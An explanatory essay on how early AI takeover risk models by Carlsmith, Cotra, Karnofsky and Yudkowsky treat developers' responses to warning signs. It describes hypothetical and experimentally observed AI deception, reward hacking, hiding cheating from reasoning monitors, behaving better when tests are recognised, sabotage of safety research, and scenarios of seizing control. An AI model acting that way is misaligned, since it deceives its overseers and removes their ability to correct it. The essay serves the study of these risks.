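# How AI risk models written before 2023 assumed developers would respond to warning signs

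## Warning signs, developer restraint and how risk models use them

Since the 2000s, writers have asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Much of their work concerns misaligned systems, which pursue ends their developers did not intend. The main concern is AI takeover, in which such systems seize control from humanity. A risk model describes the steps by which that could happen, and it may be a story, a list of arguments or a table of probabilities. Its author has to make assumptions about people as well as machines, because companies build these systems, and a company that sees signs of danger can wait, repair the system or stop.

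Four accounts written before 2023 became especially influential: Paul Christiano's stories of gradually lost control (2019), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of lethalities (2022), Ajeya Cotra's takeover scenario (2022) and the forecasts of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022). They rest on different assumptions about what developers would do on seeing danger, and these assumptions are not always explicit.

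### The basic terms

A warning sign is evidence, before any irrecoverable harm, that an AI system is or may become dangerous. For example, testers running a system on a closed laboratory network might learn from the logs that it lied to them about how it did a task, even though the lie caused no harm. A warning shot is a warning sign in the form of a harmful event that people notice and survive. A system that keeps a firm's accounts might, for example, divert customers' money until the bank traces the transfers and freezes them.

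Writers use "warning shot" in different senses. The *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by raising concern. It applies "warning sign" to any event that raises concern, and adds that people sometimes treat the two as synonyms. Policy writers use "warning shot" more broadly. The *Q&A* on AI loss of control from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, discusses warning shots as something to track and report to policymakers before a point of no return. Some disputes about whether warnings will come are partly about what the word means, since a person who expects no survivable global catastrophe may still expect plenty of alarming laboratory tests.

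Developer restraint is any choice by an AI developer to delay, limit, repair or abandon a system because of danger. A company exercises restraint if it postpones a release by three months to retrain a system that lied to its testers, but not if it postpones the release because its data centre is behind schedule.

Deploying a system means giving it the ability to act on the world outside the laboratory. A developer that lets a system make purchases and pay suppliers has deployed it, even if the system is never sold to the public.

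Any estimate of the danger from advanced AI depends on how people respond to warnings, since a dangerous system harms no one if nobody builds it or if somebody stops it in time. Proof that half of all designs for advanced AI are dangerous would not, alone, give a probability of catastrophe. If developers recognised and shelved nine in ten of the dangerous designs, only one in twenty of all designs would be both dangerous and in use. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the same point with aeroplanes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, he argues, we should expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time.

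### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He made a draft public in April 2021 and posted it as a paper in June 2022. He broke the case for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, so a reader can see which premises depend on human conduct.

The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. If such a system has the wrong objectives, Carlsmith expects it by default to seek power in ways its designers did not intend, because power helps with almost any objective. Each probability in the table assumes the premises above it are true, and the last column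 gives the running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek unintended power once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
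| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six figures gives a total of about 5%. In a May 2022 note he raised the total to more than 10% but left the six figures in the text unchanged. He asks readers not to give the numbers much weight, with good reason, since the product ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises.

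The assumption that developers deploy misaligned systems anyway is mainly in premises three and four. Premise five adds the assumption that nobody then contains the damage.

Premise three is partly about how hard it is to build safe systems and partly about how tempting it is to deploy unsafe ones. Carlsmith worries about a system that passes its tests, does valuable work, and would seek power only in circumstances the tests did not cover. He does not expect developers to release systems that plainly fail, such as a cleaning robot that kills the family cat, because nobody would buy them. He compares the system he worries about to a species of engineered chimpanzee, cleverer than people, which scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food for designing vaccines. When the next pandemic comes, the pressure to use the chimpanzees will be very strong, even among people who know that the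 animals would take power if they could. Still, he gives the premise a probability of only 40%. He thinks that liability, regulation and the threat of personal harm will make doubtful systems less tempting, and that ordinary testing will expose many problems early.

A system can also reach the outside world without anyone deciding to release it. Carlsmith uses "unintentional deployment" to describe what happens when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence by itself. Holding back a launch does not protect a developer against this.

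Premise four explicitly includes the response to warnings. Carlsmith expects "a good number of warning shots" before any trillion-dollar failure, so for the premise to be true, people must have seen them and responded inadequately. He uses the term for misaligned power-seeking that people catch and correct in fairly weak systems, often under laboratory conditions, so many of his warning shots are warning signs in the sense given earlier. He gives the premise a 35% chance of being false because people might respond adequately, there might be limits to what the systems want or can do, and everyone has strong incentives to avoid mistakes of that size. He still thinks the premise is more likely true than not because there will be many actors, some less careful than others. He is pessimistic about international coordination and expects that once the less responsible begin to use such systems,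 the rest will feel pressure to follow.

Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on what he calls correction, which means noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from getting any. Correction may be trivial, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith is more hopeful about correction than his conclusion might suggest. He can imagine a serious incident leading to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even large-scale bans. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to a marked decline in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have held back from human cloning largely on ethical grounds. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas,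 would still be far short of humanity permanently losing control.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, to review Carlsmith's argument. He discussed the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters put 25% on premise four, against his 65%, and 5% on premise five, an eighth of his 40%. They also put 40% on premise six, against his 95%, but that premise concerns how bad the loss of control would be, not how people respond to warnings.

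### Four questions about the response to a warning

"Developers ignore the warnings" can describe several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Readers can tell these failures apart in any risk model by asking four questions.

Weak systems make clumsy mistakes, so early trouble might be easy to see. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably will not go on building systems that keep failing in the same horrible way. Carlsmith finds this too optimistic. He expects fewer warnings as systems become more capable, whether or not they have become any safer, because a capable system can predict which misconduct its developers would catch. A system that understands enough to see power as useful may also see detection as a threat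 to its goals, in which case the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or might never occur. Researchers will also have little time to work out what the first serious warning meant if dangerous systems follow soon after it.

Developers who see a warning sign may still not act on it. They may not believe that the system is dangerous, or they may believe it and judge the risk worth taking for profit, prestige or a lead over a rival. They also face real pressures towards caution. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Developers can also learn the wrong lesson from a warning and respond without restraint. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example in which a terrorist uses AI to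 make a devastating bioweapon. The AI companies conclude that the danger was bad users, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

Even a developer who stops work and repairs the system may remove only the visible symptom and leave the danger in place. If developers penalise a system each time they catch it lying, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn not to tell lies that they would detect, and the test results would look equally clean in both cases. Carlsmith cites a case from research on digital organisms, small self-copying programs that mutate and compete. Charles Ofria wanted to keep their replication rate down, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs to make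 the environment harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some escaped deletion. Selection against visible misbehaviour was enough to produce behaviour that passed the test, even though the programs had nothing like intelligence.

Finally, restraint has to hold across all developers for long enough. One company's pause removes only the danger from its own system. Over time, unless someone prevents it, more organisations become able to build comparable systems, and the least cautious may determine how fast the others move. A safe version usually costs more or does less than a risky one (writers in the field call the difference an alignment tax), and a developer that accepts this disadvantage alone falls behind. Carlsmith draws a parallel with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in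 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote. He also gives a more hopeful example. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first to market without a general collapse in safety standards, possibly because regulation, liability and market pressure stop any of them from lowering standards too far. Whether AI comes to resemble pharmaceuticals or carbon emissions is an empirical question that theoretical models of racing companies cannot settle.

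A single "no" among the four answers is enough to leave the danger in place.

### Stipulation, argument and forecast

An author who treats the deployment of dangerous systems as near-certain may only be assuming, for the sake of argument, that developers never pause. The author's conclusion is then conditional. It describes what would happen if the assumption held and leaves open whether it does. News that a developer had paused would not refute this conclusion, but it would bear on how much of the real world the conclusion applies to.

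Another author may argue for the same conclusion by giving reasons why developers would deploy despite warnings. The reader can then test each reason separately. For instance, an argument based on competition is weaker if rival companies can agree to slow down and can check that the others have done so.

A forecast, by contrast, puts a probability on what developers will do. A single pause can't refute a forecast of 65%, but a long run of warnings that developers heeded should lower it.

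Carlsmith's report contains an assumption, an argument and a forecast. Near the end, he states as his assumption that some people will "barrel ahead anyway". The chapter on deployment argues for much the same conclusion, citing competition, usefulness, deception and the number of actors. The 65% he gives premise four is a forecast that depends on that argument. Mistaking the assumption for the forecast would badly overstate the risk. If a trillion-dollar failure were certain to happen and nobody ever contained it, premises four and five would both go to 100%, and the product of the six premises would rise from about 5% to about 20%. Developers' conduct does not account for all of that increase, because the original probabilities for those two premises also reflect possible limits on what the systems themselves could do.

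## Cotra's takeover scenario: a developer assumed to race ahead

Carlsmith estimated the probability that people would respond badly to warnings. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022), Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, instead assumed a particular response and asked what would follow. She defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up science and technology so much that the world enters a qualitatively different future. She makes her argument through a story about one invented company and one AI system.

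### Magma and Alex

The company, Magma, wants a system that can do scientific research without human help. It builds a large neural network, a program that learns from examples, and names it Alex. By the end of training, Alex should be able to do anything a scientist can do at a computer, including writing code, sending email and holding calls with collaborators. In the simplest version, Alex receives an image of a computer screen, produces a keystroke, and receives the next image.

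Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate people working at computers. After that, Magma uses reinforcement learning. Alex attempts a task and gets a numerical reward, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The tasks range from mathematical puzzles to software and business advice. People set many of the rewards by judging Alex's actions and their results, but some tasks use an automatic measure, such as a game score. Cotra calls this method human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. She chose it because it required little invention. Developers had already used each part of it on existing systems, and Magma only applies those parts to a bigger network and harder tasks.

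During the laboratory phase, Alex runs on Magma's own servers and sees only downloaded copies of parts of the internet. Engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. Cotra leaves out the possibility that Alex breaks out during training, although she thinks it plausible and considers it one reason the real risk is higher than in her story.

Magma also trains Alex to behave well. If researchers notice that Alex answers some kind of question deceptively, they write more questions of that kind, penalise the deceptive answers, retrain, and test Alex on questions they held back. They do the same for every other fault they find. Eventually they can't devise a test in which Alex lies, breaks the law or causes harm.

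Cotra expects Alex to understand where its rewards come from and what its evaluators tend to miss, because it reads papers on machine learning, works on training software and gets constant feedback from people. She compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Because evaluators make mistakes, Alex can get more reward by managing appearances than by being honest. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. In the general strategy, which she calls "playing the training game", Alex does what looks best to its evaluators and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever that brings more reward. This does limited harm while Alex is in the laboratory.

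Magma then deploys Alex, connecting hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and setting them to work on research. The copies design better chips, earn money to buy more chips, and improve their own software. This makes them more numerous and more capable, which speeds up the research further. Events soon move too fast for Magma's staff to follow in detail. They keep giving rewards, but based on crude measures, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

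As long as people could check and correct Alex, giving them roughly what they wanted was its best way to earn reward. Once the copies of Alex are strong enough to resist correction, they can earn more by taking control of the rewards. They might seize the data centre that stores the rewards, coerce the people who enter them, or feed Magma invented reports. Cotra thinks this could happen without any malfunction, because Alex would be successfully applying what it learned in training to new circumstances. If training gave Alex some goal other than reward, she expects much the same outcome, because people who can retrain Alex or shut it down are an obstacle to most goals.

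Cotra thinks the story is very unlikely to happen exactly as described. She expects slower progress, more division of labour among specialised models, and no sharp line between training a system and deploying it. She argues that the main conclusion would still hold in a more realistic story unless that story changed one of three assumptions.

### The three assumptions

- Racing forward: AI companies aggressively try to train the most powerful and world-changing models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined, if they were so inclined.
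- HFDT scales far: using HFDT to train larger models on more and harder tasks eventually produces models that can advance frontier science and technology on their own and keep becoming more powerful, with no change to the high-level training strategy.
- Naive safety effort: AI companies work hard to make their models behave safely in day-to-day situations, but are not especially vigilant about AI takeover and take only the most basic and obvious measures against it.

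If all three hold, Cotra argues, misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over. She thinks it plausible enough that HFDT scales far to examine the possibility closely. She adopts the other two assumptions, racing forward and naive safety effort, as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk, "not because I believe they are true". In her experience, discussions about the likelihood of an AI takeover often turn to how people would respond to warning signs, or whether anyone would build such powerful systems at all. She sets those questions aside to see what would happen if nobody took special measures.

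A company could care sincerely about safety and still satisfy Cotra's naive safety effort assumption. Magma, for example, trains Alex not to make prejudiced remarks, encourage self-harm or delete a customer's software, and it would regard itself as a responsible developer when it released Alex. Cotra worries that such measures are enough to make a product commercially and politically acceptable but do nothing to stop a takeover.

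One commenter on the version of *Without specific countermeasures* posted to the discussion site LessWrong found the deployment of Alex the least believable part of the story. The commenter argued that executives at large technology companies were already terrified of releasing open-ended AI systems, for fear of liability and bad publicity. Cotra's post contains a partial answer. Those fears come mainly from visible faults, which Magma's training removes, so a company that held back only for fear of embarrassment would no longer have a reason to wait. The objection still applies to the scale of the deployment. A board willing to sell a well-tested assistant might still refuse to let a million copies of it act freely, and the racing forward assumption rules out that refusal without arguing against it.

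### What Cotra expects real developers to do

Cotra concludes that AI takeover is likely if developers race forward, take only basic precautions and succeed with human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). People who cite her as predicting that AI will probably take over omit the condition in her title, "without specific countermeasures". Her conclusion also can't be used as evidence that developers will ignore warnings, because that is one of her premises.

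Cotra thinks takeover is more than 50% likely if all three assumptions hold, but in the LessWrong discussion she put her personal probability of doom from AI at "something like 25%". If by doom she means takeover, she must think it less than 50% likely that all three assumptions hold, because the chance that they hold, multiplied by the chance of takeover if they do, cannot exceed 25%. If she thought takeover 80% likely under the assumptions, the chance that they all hold could be at most about 31%. The 25% is an informal figure, and some of her doubt may concern HFDT rather than the conduct of companies, so the calculation gives no estimate of how likely she thinks developers are to race.

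Cotra reports that many safety researchers hope AI laboratories will push ahead until they reach a "dangerous zone", then pause and become more careful. She is "substantially less optimistic". If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race to build it and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to get there first. She thinks people across the world could coordinate to be more careful, but that this would take a lot of preparation and would be much easier if they agreed about the danger. At the end of the post, she writes that the racing forward assumption might prove accurate, and that the naive safety effort assumption could then become accurate in effect, because the least cautious developers would be in front.

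Cotra gives no probability for this and leaves most of her reasons out of the post, so it carries less weight than the conditional argument she defends at length. Four years later, some of the people she was writing about described a similar pressure. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes. These accounts fit Cotra's expectation of reluctant competitors better than they fit the literal racing forward assumption, especially since some developers paused parts of their work that year.

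### Penalties and patience

Magma may never get a clear warning sign. But Cotra also asks what Magma would do if Alex miscalculated and acted too soon, and researchers caught it doing something egregious, such as planning violence or getting around the company's security.

Under the naive safety effort assumption, Magma does what has worked for every other fault. Researchers give the act a large negative reward, search the records for similar acts, and penalise those too. They then build artificial situations that tempt Alex to repeat the act, and penalise Alex whenever it does. Cotra expects this to cut the rate of detectable misbehaviour dramatically, and Magma would have good reason to think it had responded to the warning.

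But Magma can penalize only the acts that people discover. Suppose Alex gains one unit of reward from a forbidden act if it goes unpunished and loses nine units if it is punished. On average, Alex gains from the act whenever the chance of punishment is below 10%. If Magma raises the penalty to 99 units, Alex gains only when the chance is below 1%. Heavier penalties deter more misconduct, but they can't deter an act that Alex is certain to get away with, such as a successful takeover, after which nobody can lower its reward.

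Like a system penalised for lying, Alex may learn to obey or only to avoid getting caught. Cotra thinks the second is more likely, because a system that always obeys misses out on reward whenever it could have cheated safely. Magma's response therefore tends to teach Alex to wait until it can cheat safely, which leaves the company with fewer warning signs to learn from.

Magma could revise old rewards when it uncovers misconduct months later. Cotra thinks Alex would then learn to maximise its reward after all revisions, and so would avoid acts that people might later discover. The researcher Carl Shulman warned that this would give even a system that does only short tasks a reason to care about the distant future, because it could gain by rewriting its own past rewards. It might also expect that if it stayed out of a successful takeover, the victorious AI systems would lower its rewards.

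Magma could stop using Alex. Cotra writes in a footnote that, unless Magma has a very long lead, refusing indefinitely to deploy Alex probably means that someone else deploys a similar and perhaps more dangerous system, so shutting Alex down could be extremely harmful. Penalties can select for patience only if Magma keeps training Alex, and the racing forward assumption explains why Magma does so even after catching it.

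### Would training produce a patient system?

Several readers doubted this argument's assumptions about Alex. One thought Alex was very unlikely to attempt a takeover early and fail. By waiting, Alex would only receive slightly lower rewards for a few months or years, whereas it could lose everything in a failed attempt, so it would wait until success was overwhelmingly likely. If so, Alex would be patient without Magma teaching it to be, and Magma would never get the warning that a failed attempt would provide.

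Others hoped, as Garfinkel had, that gradual progress would give developers warning. One commenter, Ivan Vendrov, said he would be very surprised if a single step of training produced a large jump in ability. Another, dsj, replied that ability can grow smoothly while behaviour changes all at once. A system might repeatedly consider deceiving people, correctly judge that it was not yet good enough to succeed, and behave well until it was. dsj acknowledged that this argument assumes the system is really trying to get reward.

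A commenter called TurnTrout disputed that assumption, arguing that rewards shape what a system does but the system need not come to want them. Many neuroscientists, for example, know that electrical stimulation of the brain can be intensely rewarding, yet they do not wire themselves up. Cotra answered that she was agnostic about what Alex would ultimately value. She argued that training will favour a system that tries to work out how to get the most reward, whatever its deeper motives, because it will score better than one that always does the nice thing. TurnTrout was not persuaded.

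Another critic, writing as Not Relevant, thought that a set of helpful habits learned early would already earn nearly all the available reward, leaving little pressure to replace them. Cotra disagreed, writing that in basically every complicated task a model could do slightly better by being slightly less than forthright, for instance by covering up a small flaw in its work. The critic called this "pretty convincing" but wondered whether such exceptions would make the whole system pursue reward or only exist alongside its other motives. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton makes the related argument that a model trained to follow directions within ethical limits would probably come to understand and adopt that aim before it acquired the long-term goals and self-knowledge that strategic deception requires.

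Peter McCluskey questioned how far ahead Alex would plan. He expected Magma to prefer fast training, which would produce a system more short-sighted than the people running the company. Cotra replied that Magma could give an immediate best-guess reward and correct it as results came in. This would teach long-range planning without slowing training. She thought a company would naturally do this because it would make Alex more capable. McCluskey accepted that a system trained this way might care about outcomes months ahead, and said that was fairly close to what a major danger would require.

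If Alex comes to value honesty for its own sake, Magma's penalties work as intended and the scenario ends well. Cotra's argument is strongest when evaluators make systematic mistakes that a clever system can exploit, because honesty then repeatedly earns less reward. It is weaker on how a network would respond to small, irregular opportunities to exploit mistakes, and neither side had much evidence about this in 2022.

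### Evidence that supports both sides

Even good evidence might not have produced agreement. When Cotra wrote, researchers had already collected many examples of systems that earned rewards in ways their designers did not intend. People worried about takeover cited these examples as alarming, while others found them reassuring because the faults were mostly harmless and developers could easily train them out.

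Cotra expects the disagreement to continue as systems improve. Researchers will find faults in weaker models, remove them, and gradually stop finding new ones, whether ordinary safety work has succeeded or models have learned to anticipate the tests. Tests help only if an honest system and a patient, dishonest one would perform differently on them. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that Alex is playing the training game, and that Alex would pass a round of tests 95% of the time either way. After Alex passes, they should still put the chance at 30%.

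The most informative test would give a model a real opportunity to take over, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers can stage a false opportunity, but it is hard to be sure that a capable model will be fooled. Cotra warns that by the time uncontroversial evidence arrives, a takeover attempt may be only months away or may already have happened.

Cotra also expects people to favor the comforting interpretation. A model that plays the training game can be helpful and reliable in daily use, and might help to cure diseases or cut carbon emissions before it becomes dangerous. A company or country that pulled ahead could gain a drastic economic or military advantage. Meanwhile, AI would be speeding up research, including research on AI, so people would have less time for each decision. Under these conditions, Cotra writes, it might take "truly unmistakable evidence" to create the will not to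 deploy, and such evidence might never come. This makes the racing forward assumption seem less arbitrary, because it could hold if companies merely gave ambiguous results the benefit of the doubt at each release, without anyone deciding to ignore a danger.

The discouraged reader complained that if no feasible experiment could bear on the argument, there was nothing to do. In an appendix, Cotra had compared the situation to that of aliens who expect a human spaceship in ten years and try to judge the danger by experimenting on mice. She thought the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. But she said it would shift her view if researchers, many times and in many fields, showed that a model had some ability, set up training that rewarded using it, and correctly predicted that the model would do some specific other thing instead. She also told the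 reader that she expected most technical work that reduces takeover risk to be experimental.

### Experiments on training against misbehaviour

By 2025, developers had models that wrote out long chains of reasoning before they acted, and researchers could test parts of the argument about penalties directly.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025, describes one such experiment. While training a reasoning model on programming tasks, the team found that it sometimes made the tests pass without doing the work, and often wrote that it intended to. They had a second, weaker model monitor this reasoning for cheating. The monitor caught about 95% of the two main forms of cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The team then reduced the model's reward whenever the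 monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Cheating declined at first, but with further training the model again cheated at a significant rate, and its written reasoning no longer revealed this. The team advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even though this means forgoing some improvement in behaviour.

This is close to what Cotra predicted, on a small scale. The penalty removed the warning sign, but much of the misconduct continued. However, the model was cheating on programming exercises, and nothing suggests that it was waiting for a chance to do something larger. The researchers also penalised what the model wrote about its plans, whereas Magma penalises actions.

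In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a more encouraging result in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a user needs, and trained them to reason from the principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

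A drop of that size could mean that a company has responded well to a warning, but Cotra would expect the same drop if the company had only made its system more careful. Apollo and OpenAI looked for signs of this and found that the models more often recognised that they were being tested after the training. The models also took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test than when they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests. The experiment does not show how much, so the remaining 0.4% is a poor guide to how such a model would behave where it saw no sign of a test.

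In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training, based on ordinary conversations, made the model behave well in conversations, but the model stayed misaligned when it worked on longer tasks by itself. A developer that tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

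The same team found several remedies that worked, such as preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training. The most surprising was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating there, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other tasks. This counts against a fatalistic reading of Cotra, since how a developer responds to a fault evidently greatly affects what the model learns.

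*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat, and penalised them when a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. Some models kept deceiving in ways the detector missed. When the researchers combined a strong penalty with a constraint that kept the model close to its original behaviour, training could produce honest models.

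So penalizing a system for misconduct can teach it to hide the misconduct, and a developer can't assume the system has lost the tendency to misbehave just because it is caught less often. Cotra was right about both in 2022. The experiments also produced honest behaviour under some conditions, which she considered possible but unlikely under basic methods. None of them involved a system that refrained from misconduct for months while waiting to take power, which her scenario requires.

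### Karnofsky's more cautious Magma

Cotra's appendix lists measures that go beyond Magma's naive ones. A company could train only models too weak to take control, and use their advice to make stronger ones safe. It could learn to understand a network's internal workings well enough to select for motives as well as behaviour, or have different models monitor one another. She left a fuller discussion of such measures to her manager, Holden Karnofsky, who also published her post on his blog, Cold Takes. Like Cotra, he saw the danger as conditional, arguing in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that if current methods led directly to powerful enough systems, disaster was likely by default "in the absence of specific countermeasures".

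Karnofsky let Magma take countermeasures in *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* (September 2022). A nearcast is a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. Magma still expects to build transformative AI by HFDT, but it now takes the danger of takeover seriously and leads its rivals by six months to two years. The deployment problem is the question of when to build and deploy powerful AI, given that Magma is unsure how safe its own system is and how close others are to having one.

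This Magma may hold back a system that it doesn't trust. It can spend its lead on alignment research, guard its models against theft, and make agreements with other companies so that nobody feels forced to hurry. Karnofsky adds an imagined international agency that tracks advanced AI projects and can act against dangerous ones. Once Magma has a powerful system that it has good reason to trust, it can use it for protection, such as finding security flaws, helping to monitor other projects, or making the next generation of models safer.

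Magma can no longer be sure that racing is wrong, however, because waiting is now dangerous too. Alex may take over if Magma deploys it too early, but a less careful developer may deploy something worse if Magma waits too long. Karnofsky calls these action risk and inaction risk. Magma has to weigh them using the same ambiguous test results that troubled Cotra, and its caution improves safety only while its lead lasts. If a warning sign appeared in the eighteenth month of a two-year lead, Magma would have six months to find a real fix.

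In *Racing through a minefield* (December 2022), Karnofsky extended the problem to many developers. Each wants to reach the other side first, but if one steps on a mine, everyone can be harmed. Careful developers can look for a safe path, warn the others where the mines are, and try to agree to slow the race. They should be selective about what they share, since knowledge that helps a careful developer may also help a reckless one catch up. Governments or an international body may have to watch for anyone about to step on a mine and stop them. Careful developers can also use safe, powerful systems to defend the world against dangerous ones, but only if they stay near the front of the race.

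These measures can conflict. Staying ahead means building stronger systems sooner, which leaves less time to find a safe path and gives rivals a reason to speed up. Publishing a warning sign may persuade other developers to be careful, but it may also reveal how advanced the publisher's system is. Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one and that the world is safer if it wins. Even if Karnofsky's Magma refuses to deploy Alex, repairs what it finds and persuades most of its competitors to do the same, a single developer that does not could still allow an AI takeover.

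## Yudkowsky's list: why one developer's restraint does not help

Karnofsky worried that a single careless developer could undo the caution of all the others. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that one eventually will, unless something stops every developer at once. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system with the wide range of mental abilities that people have. His list gives 43 reasons to expect such a system to kill everyone. Most are technical, but about a dozen form a single argument about what developers could do about the danger.

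Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that did one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved. He writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months. But he claims that people are not on course to find the solution in time and on the first attempt.

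### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn by building things that fail. Item 3 of the list explains why Yudkowsky thinks this will not work for AGI. He uses "first critical try" for the first time developers run a system able to kill everyone. If their methods fail on that try, nobody will be left to correct the error. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but at some point they will run a system that could kill them, and they will find out only then whether their methods work on it.

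In some of Yudkowsky's examples, a developer decides to deploy the system, as when it authorises the system to build microscopic machines. In others, no one makes that decision. A system might get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients for such machines, or break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. A system that understood people well enough to manipulate them would only need to converse with a person, and any tester who talks to it gives it that chance.

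Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment, and Cotra left it out of her story. In Yudkowsky's account, a developer that has committed to never releasing a dangerous system could still make the first critical try during testing. Deciding not to release the system may come too late, so a cautious developer would have to stop before training it.

### A deadline that caution postpones

In item 4, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, even if the leader holds back. Over time, weaker organisations will reach the same point with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers refrained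 together, they would delay the danger but not remove it.

Item 5 applies the same reasoning to a developer that builds only weak, harmless systems. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but that building one does not prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

The clearest case is item 26, a hypothetical in which researchers learn to read a network's internal workings and discover that a moderately strong system is planning to kill people. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, refuses to run it. Two years later Facebook AI Research, whose leaders Yudkowsky describes as openly scornful of AGI safety, builds its own and destroys the world. DeepMind notices the warning sign, believes it and acts on it, and the only result is that humanity dies "with more dignity". The phrase refers to a post Yudkowsky had written that April. Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom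 Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

This argument can hold even when every developer is very cautious, if there are many of them and nothing ties their decisions together. If six developers are able to build a lethal system and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing to run it, the chance that all six refuse is about 53%. With twenty developers, it is about 12%. With a hundred developers who are each 99% likely to refuse, it is still only about 37%. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because developers who saw the same evidence or obeyed the same law would tend to refuse together.

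The developer that finally runs the system need not be reckless either, since it may have found a fault, fixed it and sincerely concluded that the system was safe. In item 37, Yudkowsky writes that young scientists typically start out overoptimistic, fail, and become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. He expects no such veterans in this case, because the first major failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it.

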